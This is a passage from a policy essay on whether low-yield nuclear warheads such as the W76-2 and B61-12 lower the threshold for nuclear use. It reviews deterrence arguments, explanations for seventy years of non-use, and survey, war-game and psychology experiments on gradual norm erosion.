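Congress went further in its defense act for 1994, which banned research that could lead to a new warhead with a yield below five kilotons. Supporters of the ban feared that such a warhead would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Congress repealed the ban in 2003 at the request of George W. Bush's administration, but still required its specific approval before engineers could develop such a warhead. The following year, Congress refused to fund research into advanced warhead concepts.

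The United States took more than sixteen years after the repeal to field a new small warhead. If one permission easily led to the next, the warhead should have come much sooner. In 2018, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, called for a low-yield warhead on submarine-launched missiles. The United States announced in February 2020 that it had fielded this warhead, the W76-2.

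The W76-2 is a modified version of an older warhead with a yield of about 90 kilotons. In such warheads, a smaller nuclear explosion, the primary, sets off a much larger one, the secondary. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the American method as "turning off" the secondary so that only the primary explodes. Outside experts put the resulting yield at about five kilotons. The change was quick and cheap, and it did not increase the total number of American warheads.

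The B61-12 bomb went into production in 2021. Older versions of the B61 had the same lowest setting of 0.3 kilotons, so the United States already had a low-yield weapon. The main change is a guided tail that makes the bomb far more accurate. Aircraft must carry it to the target, while a submarine can launch a W76-2 from thousands of kilometres away.

The 2018 review also proposed a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships or submarines, to replace one that the Obama administration had retired. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the W76-2 but declined to pursue the missile. Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop it anyway. In *Forward Deployment of Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons Is Needed to Deter Adversary Aggression*, Peters and Glickman (2025) expected no missile before 2034, because building it requires new factories and suppliers.

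The arguments for these weapons show some evidence of creep. Christopher Ford presented the W76-2 as a modest supplement and emphasized that the United States would not return to Cold War weapons near the front. Five years later, Peters and Glickman called the W76-2, the planned cruise missile and a new missile for bombers "necessary but insufficient". They wanted nuclear missiles based in Europe and Asia on aircraft, ships and land launchers. Their paper was a proposal from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and not a government decision. Its main argument was the growth of Russian and Chinese forces, which could have led to the same demand even without the W76-2.

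### Russian and Chinese forces

Russia has far more of these weapons than the United States. The State Department estimated in 2024 that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads for short- and medium-range use, according to Peters and Glickman, while the United States had fewer than 200. Many Russian missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The New START treaty never covered these short-range weapons. It limited the two countries' long-range forces until it expired in February 2026.

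Russia relied more on small warheads as its conventional forces declined. Its military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use in response to a large conventional attack. Western analysts called the idea "escalate to de-escalate", meaning that Russia would use one or two small weapons to frighten an enemy into stopping a war that Russia was losing. Russian strategists dispute that description.

Russia's doctrine became stricter in 2010, allowing a nuclear response to conventional attack only if the state's very existence was in danger. In November 2024, Russia loosened this condition to a "critical threat" to its own or Belarus's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Prasad also points to a new provision on attacks by a country that has a nuclear-armed state's support, a description that plainly fits Ukraine. Russia had also announced in 2023 that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in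 Belarus. Yet it has fought in Ukraine since February 2022, suffered serious defeats and made repeated nuclear threats without using a nuclear weapon.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, roughly 100 of them assigned to regional missiles. In 2025 the Pentagon said China was "probably pursuing" nuclear weapons with yields below ten kilotons. It considered the DF-26, an accurate missile that can reach American bases in the western Pacific, well suited to deliver them. Chinese engineers could make such a weapon by disabling the secondary of an existing warhead, as the Americans did, without needing a new design.

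China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and colleagues found little evidence that the government had abandoned this policy, although the Pentagon thinks China might abandon it if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless. Monitoring stations had detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test, but the international test-ban organization could not determine their cause.

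Smaller nuclear powers have also developed short-range weapons. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that allows nuclear use even against some non-nuclear threats to its leaders. Prasad argues that each such program helps other governments justify their own. American officials cited Russia's arsenal when they proposed the W76-2, and Russia cites NATO's strength. This is creep in possession and doctrine, though a government that fears a rival's weapons may want its own without becoming more comfortable with nuclear war.

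### The case for a small reply

Supporters of the W76-2, a low-yield warhead, claim that it makes nuclear war less likely. In their scenario, Russia is losing a war against NATO and explodes one or two small nuclear weapons over allied territory. If the American president had only large warheads, he could either order a far larger attack, which would probably lead to the destruction of American cities, or let the Russian strike succeed. A Russian leader who expected him to back down might take the risk. A small warhead gives the president a reply he might order, so the Russian leader has less reason to strike.

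The reasoning can be put as a simple calculation. Let $G$ be what an attacker gains if the victim does not respond, $L$ what the attacker loses if the victim does, and $p$ the probability of a response. A limited strike does not pay if

$$pL > (1-p)G.$$

Suppose a strike would gain the attacker 10 if the president did not respond. A massive response would inflict a loss of 1,000, but the attacker sees only a 0.5% chance that the president would order it. The expected loss is then 5 and the expected gain almost 10, so the attacker has reason to strike. A small response might inflict a loss of only 50, but if the attacker sees a 40% chance of it, the expected loss is 20 and the expected gain 6. The smaller threat is the better deterrent because the attacker finds it more credible. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the attacker saw even a 2% chance of a massive response,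 the large warheads alone would deter the strike.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had made a similar case a decade before the W76-2. In The Dartmouth's *Prof urges US to keep certain nukes* (2009), Press said such weapons would give a president "an acceptable retaliatory capability" in terrible circumstances. He and Lieber also thought that after a limited nuclear strike, the least bad option might be to destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons. In *The Counterforce Fantasy*, Lodal agreed that a president needs credible options other than destroying cities, but he thought a disarming strike was a fantasy.

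The United States already had low-yield bombs and air-launched missiles, so the W76-2's supporters also had to explain why the country needed a low-yield warhead on submarines. They argued that ballistic missiles arrive quickly and are hard to intercept, and that some submarines are always at sea. American bombers do not normally stand ready with nuclear weapons on board, and an enemy might destroy them on the ground or shoot them down.

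Christopher Ford's paper rejected matching Russia's short-range arsenal, partly because doing so might suggest that Russian territory was safe from retaliation. It also did not promise that the United States would answer a small strike with a small strike. The United States wanted Russia to be unsure where, when and how it would respond, and to know only that the consequences would be unacceptable.

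### The case against

Wolfsthal saw no evidence that the size of American warheads affects whether Russia or North Korea would use nuclear weapons first. Both threaten to do so because they expect to lose a long conventional war, and new American warheads would not change that. He considered a Russian strike with a small nuclear weapon on an airfield in a Baltic state. If the United States replied with a nuclear strike on Russian territory, Russia would be under pressure to strike the American homeland. If it struck Russian troops in the Baltics instead, it would explode nuclear weapons on an ally's land. He thought NATO could still win with conventional forces, so neither reply was worth the danger.

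A leader might also be more willing to use a small warhead than a large one. A president who would never order an attack that killed millions might consider one that he expected to kill a few hundred soldiers, especially if he thought the enemy's reply would be equally limited. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said that greater precision could make the weapons more usable.

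Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also pointed out that a missile carrying the low-yield W76-2 looks exactly the same in flight as one carrying high-yield warheads. Russian officers who saw a missile rising from the ocean would have only minutes to decide what it meant. They might assume the worst and launch a full-scale attack.

In his paper, Christopher Ford replied that bombers and cruise missiles create the same uncertainty, since they too carry weapons with a choice of yields. He added that Russia knew from American statements that some submarine missiles carried small warheads. Most importantly, he argued, one missile could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, so Russia would have no reason to start an all-out nuclear war before it landed. Perkovich (2020), in *Critiquing the State Department's Nuclear Posture Clarification*, found the last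 point the most persuasive. He thought the comparison with bombers seemed more like an argument for nuclear disarmament.

The reply to the critics assumes that Russian officers would see one missile and conclude that the attack was limited. The American strategy makes this harder to believe, because it aims to keep Russia unsure how large the American response will be. A massive Russian response to a single missile would be irrational, but the officers might wonder whether other missiles were about to follow.

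Perkovich accepted that a low-yield response was more believable and easier to reconcile with the laws of war than a high-yield one. His main complaint was that nobody had said what the W76-2 was supposed to hit that other low-yield weapons could not. Without knowing the likely targets, it is hard to judge whether the warhead would calm a crisis or worsen it. He nevertheless saw little to gain from removing it, because it was already deployed and allies did not seem to object. His tolerance is a mild example of the adjustment that people who warn of creep expect, though it extended only to possessing the weapon and not to using it.

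### Five explanations for non-use

These disagreements depend partly on why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) argues that researchers usually compare only two explanations, fear of retaliation and moral restraint, and that each covers several different ideas. The article distinguishes five explanations and considers what each predicts about precise low-yield weapons.

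| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | Effect of precise small warheads on the chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nuclear war would be catastrophic | May rise |
| Credibility | They believe the enemy would retaliate | May fall |
| Taboo | Nuclear weapons are unacceptable at any size | Little or no change |
| Protection of civilians | Nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately | May rise |
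| Contestation | The outcome depends on which moral arguments prevail | May rise or fall |

The cost explanation counts most heavily against small warheads. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that even a possibility of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack, because the damage would be so great. If both sides expect limited damage, that fear weakens. The credibility explanation favors small warheads, because it assumes that leaders discount threats they don't believe, however terrible. In the calculation above, small warheads reduce $L$ and raise $p$, and the two explanations differ on which change matters more.

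Both could be right about different leaders. An American low-yield warhead might make Russia less likely to strike first, because an American reply is more believable. It might also make an American president more likely to strike first in another war, because the expected harm is lower. Goddard and Larkin add that very precise weapons could endanger even a credible balance. A government that thought it could destroy its enemy's missiles might be tempted to try, and the enemy might fire first for fear of losing them.

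If the taboo explanation is right, the size of the warhead doesn't matter. During the Korean War, an American official observed that a nuclear strike and a conventional one could achieve the same military result but have vastly different effects on world opinion. If leaders still think this way, they will be no more willing to use a 0.3-kiloton bomb than a 300-kiloton one. Evidence that officials had started to rule out large warheads but treat small ones as an ordinary military choice would count against this explanation.

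If leaders hold back to protect civilians, they should be much more reluctant to strike a target in a city than a ship at sea or a missile silo in a desert, where they would expect fewer civilian deaths. The neutron bomb dispute is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the bomb promised less damage to towns but met unusually strong opposition. Surveys that vary the number of civilian deaths can test the explanation more directly, though most respondents will never have to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

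Contestation is hard to disprove because it predicts no particular outcome. The result depends on whether opponents of nuclear weapons or advocates of precision persuade more people.

### Three million deaths or seven hundred

The most striking figures in favor of precise warheads come from Lieber and Press's 2009 estimate of the deaths from an American attack on China's long-range missile silos. *Nuclear Shibboleths* reports that an attack with Minuteman III missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while one with precise weapons might kill as few as 700.

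The difference comes largely from accuracy. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft, and a warhead has to explode close to it to destroy it. The distance at which a given blast pressure occurs grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a 300-kiloton warhead has a thousand times the yield of a 0.3-kiloton one but only about ten times the reach:

$$\left(\frac{300}{0.3}\right)^{1/3} = 10.$$

Half of all Minuteman III warheads would land within about 120 to 200 metres of their target. For the B61-12 bomb, that distance may be under five metres, which would make it at least 24 times as accurate. This accuracy would more than make up for the smaller destructive radius of the bomb's lowest yield setting, so planners could destroy the same silo with a far smaller explosion.

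The estimate also assumes that the weapons explode in the air. An explosion at ground level sucks up soil, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind as fallout, which can kill people far from the target. A weapon that explodes high enough to keep its fireball off the ground produces much less local fallout. Lieber and Press wrote that accurate weapons make it possible to plan attacks with "virtually no radioactive fallout". If a faulty fuse didn't set off the bomb until it hit the ground, the assumption of an air burst would be wrong.

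The target has changed since 2009, when China had about twenty silos for long-range missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count about 350 new ones, most of them in three fields that China began building in the northern desert in 2020. An attack on all of them would need many more warheads, but fewer people live near the desert silos, so the figure of 700 cannot simply be scaled to fit. Bombers would also have to reach sites deep inside China to drop B61-12s.

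Retaliation matters even more. The estimates of 700 and 3 million deaths cover only people killed by the attack on the silos, so a president who compared them would be leaving out everyone who died afterwards. China has mobile missiles in tunnels across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop it from retaliating with at least some of them. One surviving missile that reached an American city could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

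### How humanitarian arguments cut both ways

Campaigners against nuclear weapons often argue that the weapons kill indiscriminately. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, calls them the most "inhumane and indiscriminate" weapons ever created. The argument is strong against a 300-kiloton warhead used near a city. But if indiscriminate harm is the only objection, an advocate of more precise weapons can agree with the campaigners and propose a weapon that causes less of that harm.

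In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned a nuclear strategy that relied on the threat of mass slaughter, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that their concern was a moral reason to build more precise weapons. In 2013 the Obama administration ordered the military to make its nuclear plans follow the legal rules that protect civilians. Some legal scholars have since argued that an accurate, low-yield strike on a military target could be lawful. The rules may make a nuclear war less terrible, but they could also lead a future president to believe there is an acceptable way to start one.

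*Nuclear Shibboleths* suggests that, in the extreme case, people might come to care more about a weapon's precision than about whether it is nuclear. A five-kiloton strike on a remote base might then seem closer to a conventional bombing than to Hiroshima. This would be the kind of threshold creep Schelling feared, because the rule would no longer forbid all nuclear weapons, only those that would kill too many people.

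Concern for civilians can also support disarmament. Perkovich argued that if low-yield weapons are enough to deter a limited war and are easier to use lawfully, the United States and Russia should negotiate deep cuts in their thousands of high-yield warheads. Campaigners object that a government cannot control how the enemy responds, even to a precise strike. Greater accuracy would not address that objection or the simpler belief that nobody should use a nuclear weapon at all.

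Advocates of precise weapons also do not always stay committed to sparing civilians. Lieber and Press, two of the best known, urged the United States in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) to reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians with nuclear weapons. The ban covers attacks on cities, even in retaliation for a major nuclear attack on the American homeland. Precision was supposed to replace indiscriminate threats, but Lieber and Press thought that reconsidering the ban might help to avoid a costly arms race with two rivals.

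### Seventy years without use

Nuclear powers have had small warheads for some seventy years and have not used them, even in wars where they faced stalemate or defeat. In early 1968, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began planning to bring nuclear weapons into South Vietnam in case his troops could not hold the besieged base at Khe Sanh. President Johnson stopped the planning when he learned of it. The Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using its small warheads. India and Pakistan, which both have short-range nuclear missiles, fought briefly in May 2025 without using nuclear weapons.

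This history counts strongly against the idea that having small warheads steadily wears down leaders' inhibitions about using them. The danger should have been greatest after decades of training and planning with thousands of these weapons, but in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew most of theirs from forward positions. Eisenhower compared nuclear weapons to bullets in 1955, while later presidents who had a much wider choice of small warheads spoke of them far more cautiously.

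The same history cannot show that small warheads are safe, because nobody has used large ones either. All five explanations are compatible with a record of no use. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan did not use nuclear weapons even though their opponents had none, which suggests that fear of immediate nuclear retaliation is not the whole explanation. But each superpower had other reasons to hold back, including how the other might react and the precedent that using the weapons would set.

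Seventy years is also a short time in which to measure the risk of a rare event. If the chance of a small warhead being used were the same every year, and each year were independent of the others, seventy years without use would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as about 4%. That is roughly a one-in-three chance over a decade. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of use cannot establish that. The risk has also surely not been constant, as this calculation assumes.

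Most of these small warheads also lacked the accuracy that now worries critics. Cold War planners expected many of them to explode in or near German towns, often in large numbers, so a commander could hardly have expected them to spare civilians. The guided B61-12 has been in service for only a few years, and no president is publicly known to have faced a crisis in which advisers recommended using one.

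## Experiments: surveys, war games and laboratory studies of gradual change

Researchers cannot rerun a nuclear crisis to see what a smaller warhead would change, so they study hypothetical decisions instead. They have surveyed the public, read the records of officials' war games and built an online game for volunteers. Psychologists working on other subjects have tested how people react when someone breaks a rule a little at a time.

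Threshold creep is a claim about change over years, but most of these studies observe participants in a single session. They can still test parts of the claim, especially whether people object to nuclear weapons themselves or mainly to the number of deaths.

### The kind of weapon and the number of dead

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill the same number of civilians. The researchers varied the conventional attack's chance of success. About one respondent in five preferred the nuclear attack when both had a 90% chance of success, and just over half did when the conventional attack had only a 45% chance.

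The study concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cared mostly about military usefulness. About four people in five chose the conventional attack when the two options differed only in the type of weapon. But they were willing to give up that preference for a better chance of success, whereas someone who held a strict taboo would have rejected the nuclear attack in every version. That willingness is a problem for anyone who relies on public opinion to restrain the use of small warheads, because supporters of these weapons often argue that only a nuclear explosion can reliably destroy certain buried targets.

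Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a much higher death toll in a 2015 survey about a ground war that Iran had started with the United States. Respondents could continue the invasion, which was expected to kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or attack an Iranian city from the air to force a surrender. Different groups read about different attacks. Sagan and Valentino restated two of the three results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reported the third.

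| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Almost half |

With the number of deaths held constant, making the attack nuclear reduced support by 11 percentage points. Making the nuclear attack twenty times as deadly reduced support by less than 10 points. The groups were separate samples, so a difference of a point or two between these effects means little, but the second effect is small for a twentyfold increase in deaths. It suggests that using a less deadly warhead would gain some public support, though perhaps no more than using conventional bombs for the same attack.

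More people would approve of the attack than would choose it. Washington Monthly reported that 59% would approve afterwards if the president had ordered the strike that killed 2 million. Sagan told Stanford University (2017) that Americans' support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The gap between choosing and approving could matter a great deal after a first nuclear strike, when a public that had not asked for it would have to decide whether to punish those responsible.

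### Legal arguments, enemies and friends

The Iran survey made people choose between two options and gave no argument against either. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran it with changes, and OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes the work. The polling company YouGov recruited 2,500 Americans. One group saw the original wording, with a choice between a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and a war that would kill 20,000 American troops. Other versions added legal and ethical arguments or let people give their views without choosing either option. Support for attacking civilians was much lower among people who had read the arguments, and a majority respected the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians and prisoners in war.

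These results don't necessarily contradict the original ones. A person can believe that bombing a city is wrong and still choose it when the survey's only other option is the death of 20,000 soldiers. It is debatable which version is closer to a real decision. Presidents have lawyers and allies who would object, and they can look for a third option, but they also have generals and grieving families pressing them to end the war. The important finding for threshold creep is that restraint depends partly on whether anyone brings up the rule. If officials gradually stopped mentioning the law when they discussed small warheads, public opposition could weaken even if nobody rejected the norm.

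In *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO and found firmer opposition to nuclear use. Respondents rejected even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area. Concern for civilians can't explain this, since the explosion was not supposed to kill any. The result is consistent with either a taboo or a fear that any nuclear explosion would start a much larger war.

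The Americans were considering an attack on a country without nuclear weapons, while the Russians were considering a war with an alliance that could destroy their country. Some Russians may also have been reluctant to give a stranger an honest answer about military policy. The results therefore don't show that Russians hold the taboo and Americans don't. Researchers would have to put the same scenario to both publics to separate national attitudes from fear of retaliation.

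Foreign reactions matter too, because creep requires outsiders to grow used to violations. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, an American policy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that proportionately more people in other countries, especially in Western Europe, would doubt it was just. A political scientist writing in Lawfare tested a similar expectation with surveys in the United States and India. Respondents read about either a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a buried weapons laboratory, and the experiment varied which country used nuclear weapons. Respondents supported the attack no less when an ally or partner carried it out than when their own government did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country.

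If governments follow this opinion, a state that used a small warhead might face less anger from its allies than NSC-68 assumed. However, none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, and a strike that might bring retaliation on everyone in the region could get a very different reception. The surveys also didn't cover Western Europe, where NSC-68 had expected the strongest doubts.

### A small strike beside a large one

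Surveys about one strike at a time leave out the list of options that real military plans usually contain. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested whether a nuclear strike looks more acceptable beside a deadlier one. They borrowed the idea from research on shopping, where a buyer may like a price better after seeing a higher one.

They surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. The scenario was again a war with Iran that the United States expected to win. Most groups read an article giving the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued, which ranged from 100 to 40,000. One group read only about political tension and public opposition to the war. Respondents then chose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike. Half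 were told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half were told it would kill 2 million. In nearly every version, the strike would prevent all further American deaths.

Later in the survey, all respondents learned that the military was now considering two targets in the city. Striking one would kill 100,000 civilians, and striking the other would kill 2 million. Respondents then chose again, this time among the two strikes and the ground war.

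Slovic and colleagues found that support for nuclear use rose with the number of endangered troops, even among people otherwise opposed to nuclear weapons. They also found a "lesser evil" effect, in which people appalled by a nuclear strike may come to support it when the alternative would kill millions. Support for even the deadlier strike was significant when continuing the war would kill only 100 Americans, but lower when the article participants read did not mention troop deaths.

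The comparison is most revealing for people who first saw the less deadly strike and rejected it. The 2-million-death strike gives them no new reason to prefer 100,000 deaths to a ground war, so if they switch, the comparison has probably distorted their judgment by changing how the smaller strike feels. People who first saw only the deadlier strike may have rejected it because it killed too many. They can reasonably accept the smaller one when it becomes available, so their switch might be a considered preference.

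Another part of the experiment described a nuclear strike that would save 8,000 American soldiers. In one version it would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another from 8,000 to none. Respondents were less willing to support the strike that left 12,000 to die. If the value people place on saving a life depends on what else is in the description, an official who writes a list of military options has some influence over the choice, whatever the president believes about nuclear weapons.

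The smaller strike in this survey would still kill more people than most wars do, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a 0.3-kiloton explosion at a remote base. It does suggest one way a large arsenal could make small warheads easier to use, since an adviser who recommends one can truthfully say that every other option on the list is worse.

### The same warheads in a survey and a game

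In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) addressed the dispute over low-yield warheads more directly. In a survey and an online war game called SIGNAL, they gave some participants small nuclear weapons and others only large ones. The small weapons were accurate, low-yield warheads and nuclear weapons that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of an imaginary country through a crisis. A rival planned a military base in a neighboring state, then an unidentified attacker struck computer networks, and finally the country faced a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend as many military, economic and diplomatic measures as they liked. In each comparison, the rival had the same types of weapons as the respondent's country.

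The game put three players on a map of hexagons. Two had nuclear weapons, while the third had only conventional forces and slightly better access to resources. Players scored points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. In each of five rounds, they signaled what they might do, sometimes as a bluff, and then acted. A high-yield weapon permanently destroyed six hexagons, and a low-yield one destroyed one. The researchers analyzed 425 games, 216 of which included low-yield weapons.

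The regression results in the article give these approximate rates:

| Outcome | Large weapons only | Large and small weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: recommended any nuclear use | 33% | 60% to 64% |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% |
| Survey: ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
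| Games with high-yield use | 71% | 69% |

The first row gives a range because the article's text and table report different values for the same result. On either value, the chance that a respondent recommended nuclear use nearly doubled. High-yield recommendations fell by 13 points, which supports the claim that people use small weapons in place of large ones. But nuclear recommendations overall rose by at least 27 points, so most of the added support for small weapons came from people who would otherwise not have recommended nuclear use. Both changes were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large.

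This is the clearest experimental evidence that small warheads lower the threshold, but the survey's design may exaggerate the effect. Participants with small weapons had several nuclear options to choose from, while the others had only the high-yield one. Because participants could choose as many options as they liked, adding nuclear options would tend to increase the number who chose at least one. This objection applies less to the share who made nuclear use their top recommendation, which rose only from 9% to 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The small warheads seem to have had more effect on whether people considered nuclear use than on whether they made it their top recommendation.

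In the game, adding small weapons made almost no difference. With 425 games, the experiment could have missed a real change of up to about eight points in either direction, but not one as large as the change in the survey. The small fall in high-yield use could also be due to chance. Small weapons may have made little difference because players cared more about whether their rival had nuclear weapons than about which type, or because the threshold in the game was already too low to fall much further. Even without small weapons, players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of games.

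The last round helps to explain that figure, because players knew in advance that nobody could retaliate after it. When only large weapons were available, the first nuclear use came in that round in about 12% of games. Fear of retaliation had presumably restrained some of those players until then, and a taboo did not stop them once that fear was gone. This is unsurprising in a game, where a nuclear strike only removes hexagons from a screen.

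Goldblum explained in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that nobody wants real-world experimental data on nuclear use, so researchers have to use fictional data. The researchers recruited players who were easy to reach, including some from a social science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and some from an online marketplace for small jobs. Few were likely to have had command experience. Players who had worked in national security were not clearly more or less likely than others to use nuclear weapons, although there was significantly more high-yield use in games with more of these players.

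### Officials around a table

The political scientist Reid Pauly studied war games with more experienced players. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) draws on declassified records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They worried that the enemy would retaliate and that the United States would gain a reputation as a warmonger.

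The contrast with SIGNAL is large, and expertise is only one possible reason for it. Officials had to justify themselves to colleagues who would remember what they had said. They were also playing the United States, with its actual allies and history, while SIGNAL players were Green, Purple or Orange and competed for points against strangers. Reddie and Goldblum left out real countries so that players would respond to the strategic problem and not to their opinions of China or Russia, but this also removed most of what could make a nuclear strike seem shameful.

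Neither kind of game imposes real consequences. This could make players more reckless than they would be in a war, or more cautious, because they don't feel the panic and anger that a real attack would cause. The games Pauly studied also took place decades before the latest accurate warheads were developed. Many traditional war games stop as soon as somebody uses a nuclear weapon, so they can measure how reluctant players are to use the first one, but not whether they would use a second more readily.

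Gelpi and Assaf (2020) similarly complained that surveys presented scenarios "stripped of real political stakes and context". They built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. A real politician challenging a norm is closer to how erosion would begin than an invented war is. But in a polarized campaign, respondents also react to the candidate, so it is hard to tell a changed view of nuclear weapons from party loyalty.

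### Small steps in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied gradual change more directly, although not with weapons. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman ran four experiments for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), in which participants checked other people's estimates. The estimates became dishonest either gradually or in a single jump. Participants were more likely to accept the dishonest estimates when the change was gradual, partly because they failed to notice it.

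This study makes the comparison needed to test Volokh's small-change mechanism, because similar watchdogs faced the same total departure at different speeds. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in work on other papers. She denies this. This study was not among those papers, but its result needs support from independent researchers.

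*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues, reports four studies of people who break rules, rather than those who watch. Each study had several rounds, and participants behaved worse when opportunities for misconduct grew gradually. They seem to have excused small wrongs in ways that also let them excuse larger ones. Using tear gas might affect an army similarly, if officers who had learned to call one chemical humane then said the same of the next. In Vietnam, officers did not go on to call lethal gas humane.

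The watchdog's mistake depends on what each new act is compared with. Suppose a watchdog will tolerate a departure of up to $d$, and someone moves away from the rule in equal steps of size $s$. After $n$ steps the total departure is $ns$. A watchdog who compares each act with the previous one objects only if

$$s > d,$$

so steps smaller than $d$ can continue forever. One who compares each act with the original rule objects as soon as

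$$ns > d.$$

If both watchdogs have a tolerance of 50 cents and each step is 40 cents, the first never objects and the second objects at the second step, even though they are equally strict.

Treaties and inspectors make it easier to compare an event with a fixed standard. A laboratory that finds CS in a trench compares it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text has not changed since 1997, rather than with what soldiers found there a month earlier. Newspaper readers are more likely to compare it with last month's news. The findings from laboratory studies of gradual change therefore apply better to public attention than to formal investigations, and better to practices with no agreed text than to those covered by a treaty.

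*The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, concerns how people sort cases into categories. Accepting one case into a category can stretch the category, so that similar cases seem to belong too. A slippery slope argument is more persuasive when the first case resembles the last.

If people apply this to chemicals, accepting tear gas as "non-lethal" should help the case for an incapacitant more than the case for sarin. Yet governments rejected aerosolized incapacitants in 2021, perhaps because the deaths in Moscow convinced them that incapacitants weren't similar to tear gas. The same mechanism can also strengthen a ban, because once people classify tear gas in a trench as a chemical weapon, they may find it easier to treat other mild agents the same way. The effect depends on how people classify the first borderline case,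 which governments dispute.

David Levari and colleagues found a different way a boundary can become stricter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), participants looked at hundreds of dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had previously called purple. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became scarce, participants started to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted earlier. In the dot experiments, warning participants about the effect did not prevent it.

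This is the reverse of creep. If grave violations become rare, people may judge mild ones more harshly, which could partly explain why a grenade that made one man's eyes water led to an international investigation. The same effect could make tear gas seem trivial after a series of nerve-gas attacks. Neither conclusion follows directly from an experiment with dots, because participants made hundreds of quick judgments with nothing at stake, whereas governments have time to argue, and reasons to exaggerate or play down what their allies and enemies do.

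### Attitudes over seventy years

American pollsters have asked about Hiroshima since 1945, which provides a longer record. That August, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. In 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 56% thought the bombings had been justified. A more recent Pew survey, reported in Al Majalla's *80 years on, the world still has much to learn from Hiroshima*, found that 35% thought they were justified, 31% thought they were unjustified and the rest were unsure.

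The latest fall in approval is probably smaller than it looks, because about a third of respondents were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 53% still thought the bombings were justified. Pollsters also changed the wording of the question over the years. Even so, approval declined greatly over a period when the United States built thousands of small warheads and trained soldiers to fire them. If living with these weapons had steadily made Americans more comfortable with nuclear use, approval of the bombings should at least have stayed level.

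But the older polls measure what people think about a finished war with a known outcome, while the scenarios measure what they say they would do under pressure. In 2015, 56% defended the bombing of Hiroshima, and 56% in that year's Iran survey preferred to destroy a city to save American troops. A public can come to regret one nuclear attack and still be willing to support another when the war described in a survey is difficult enough.

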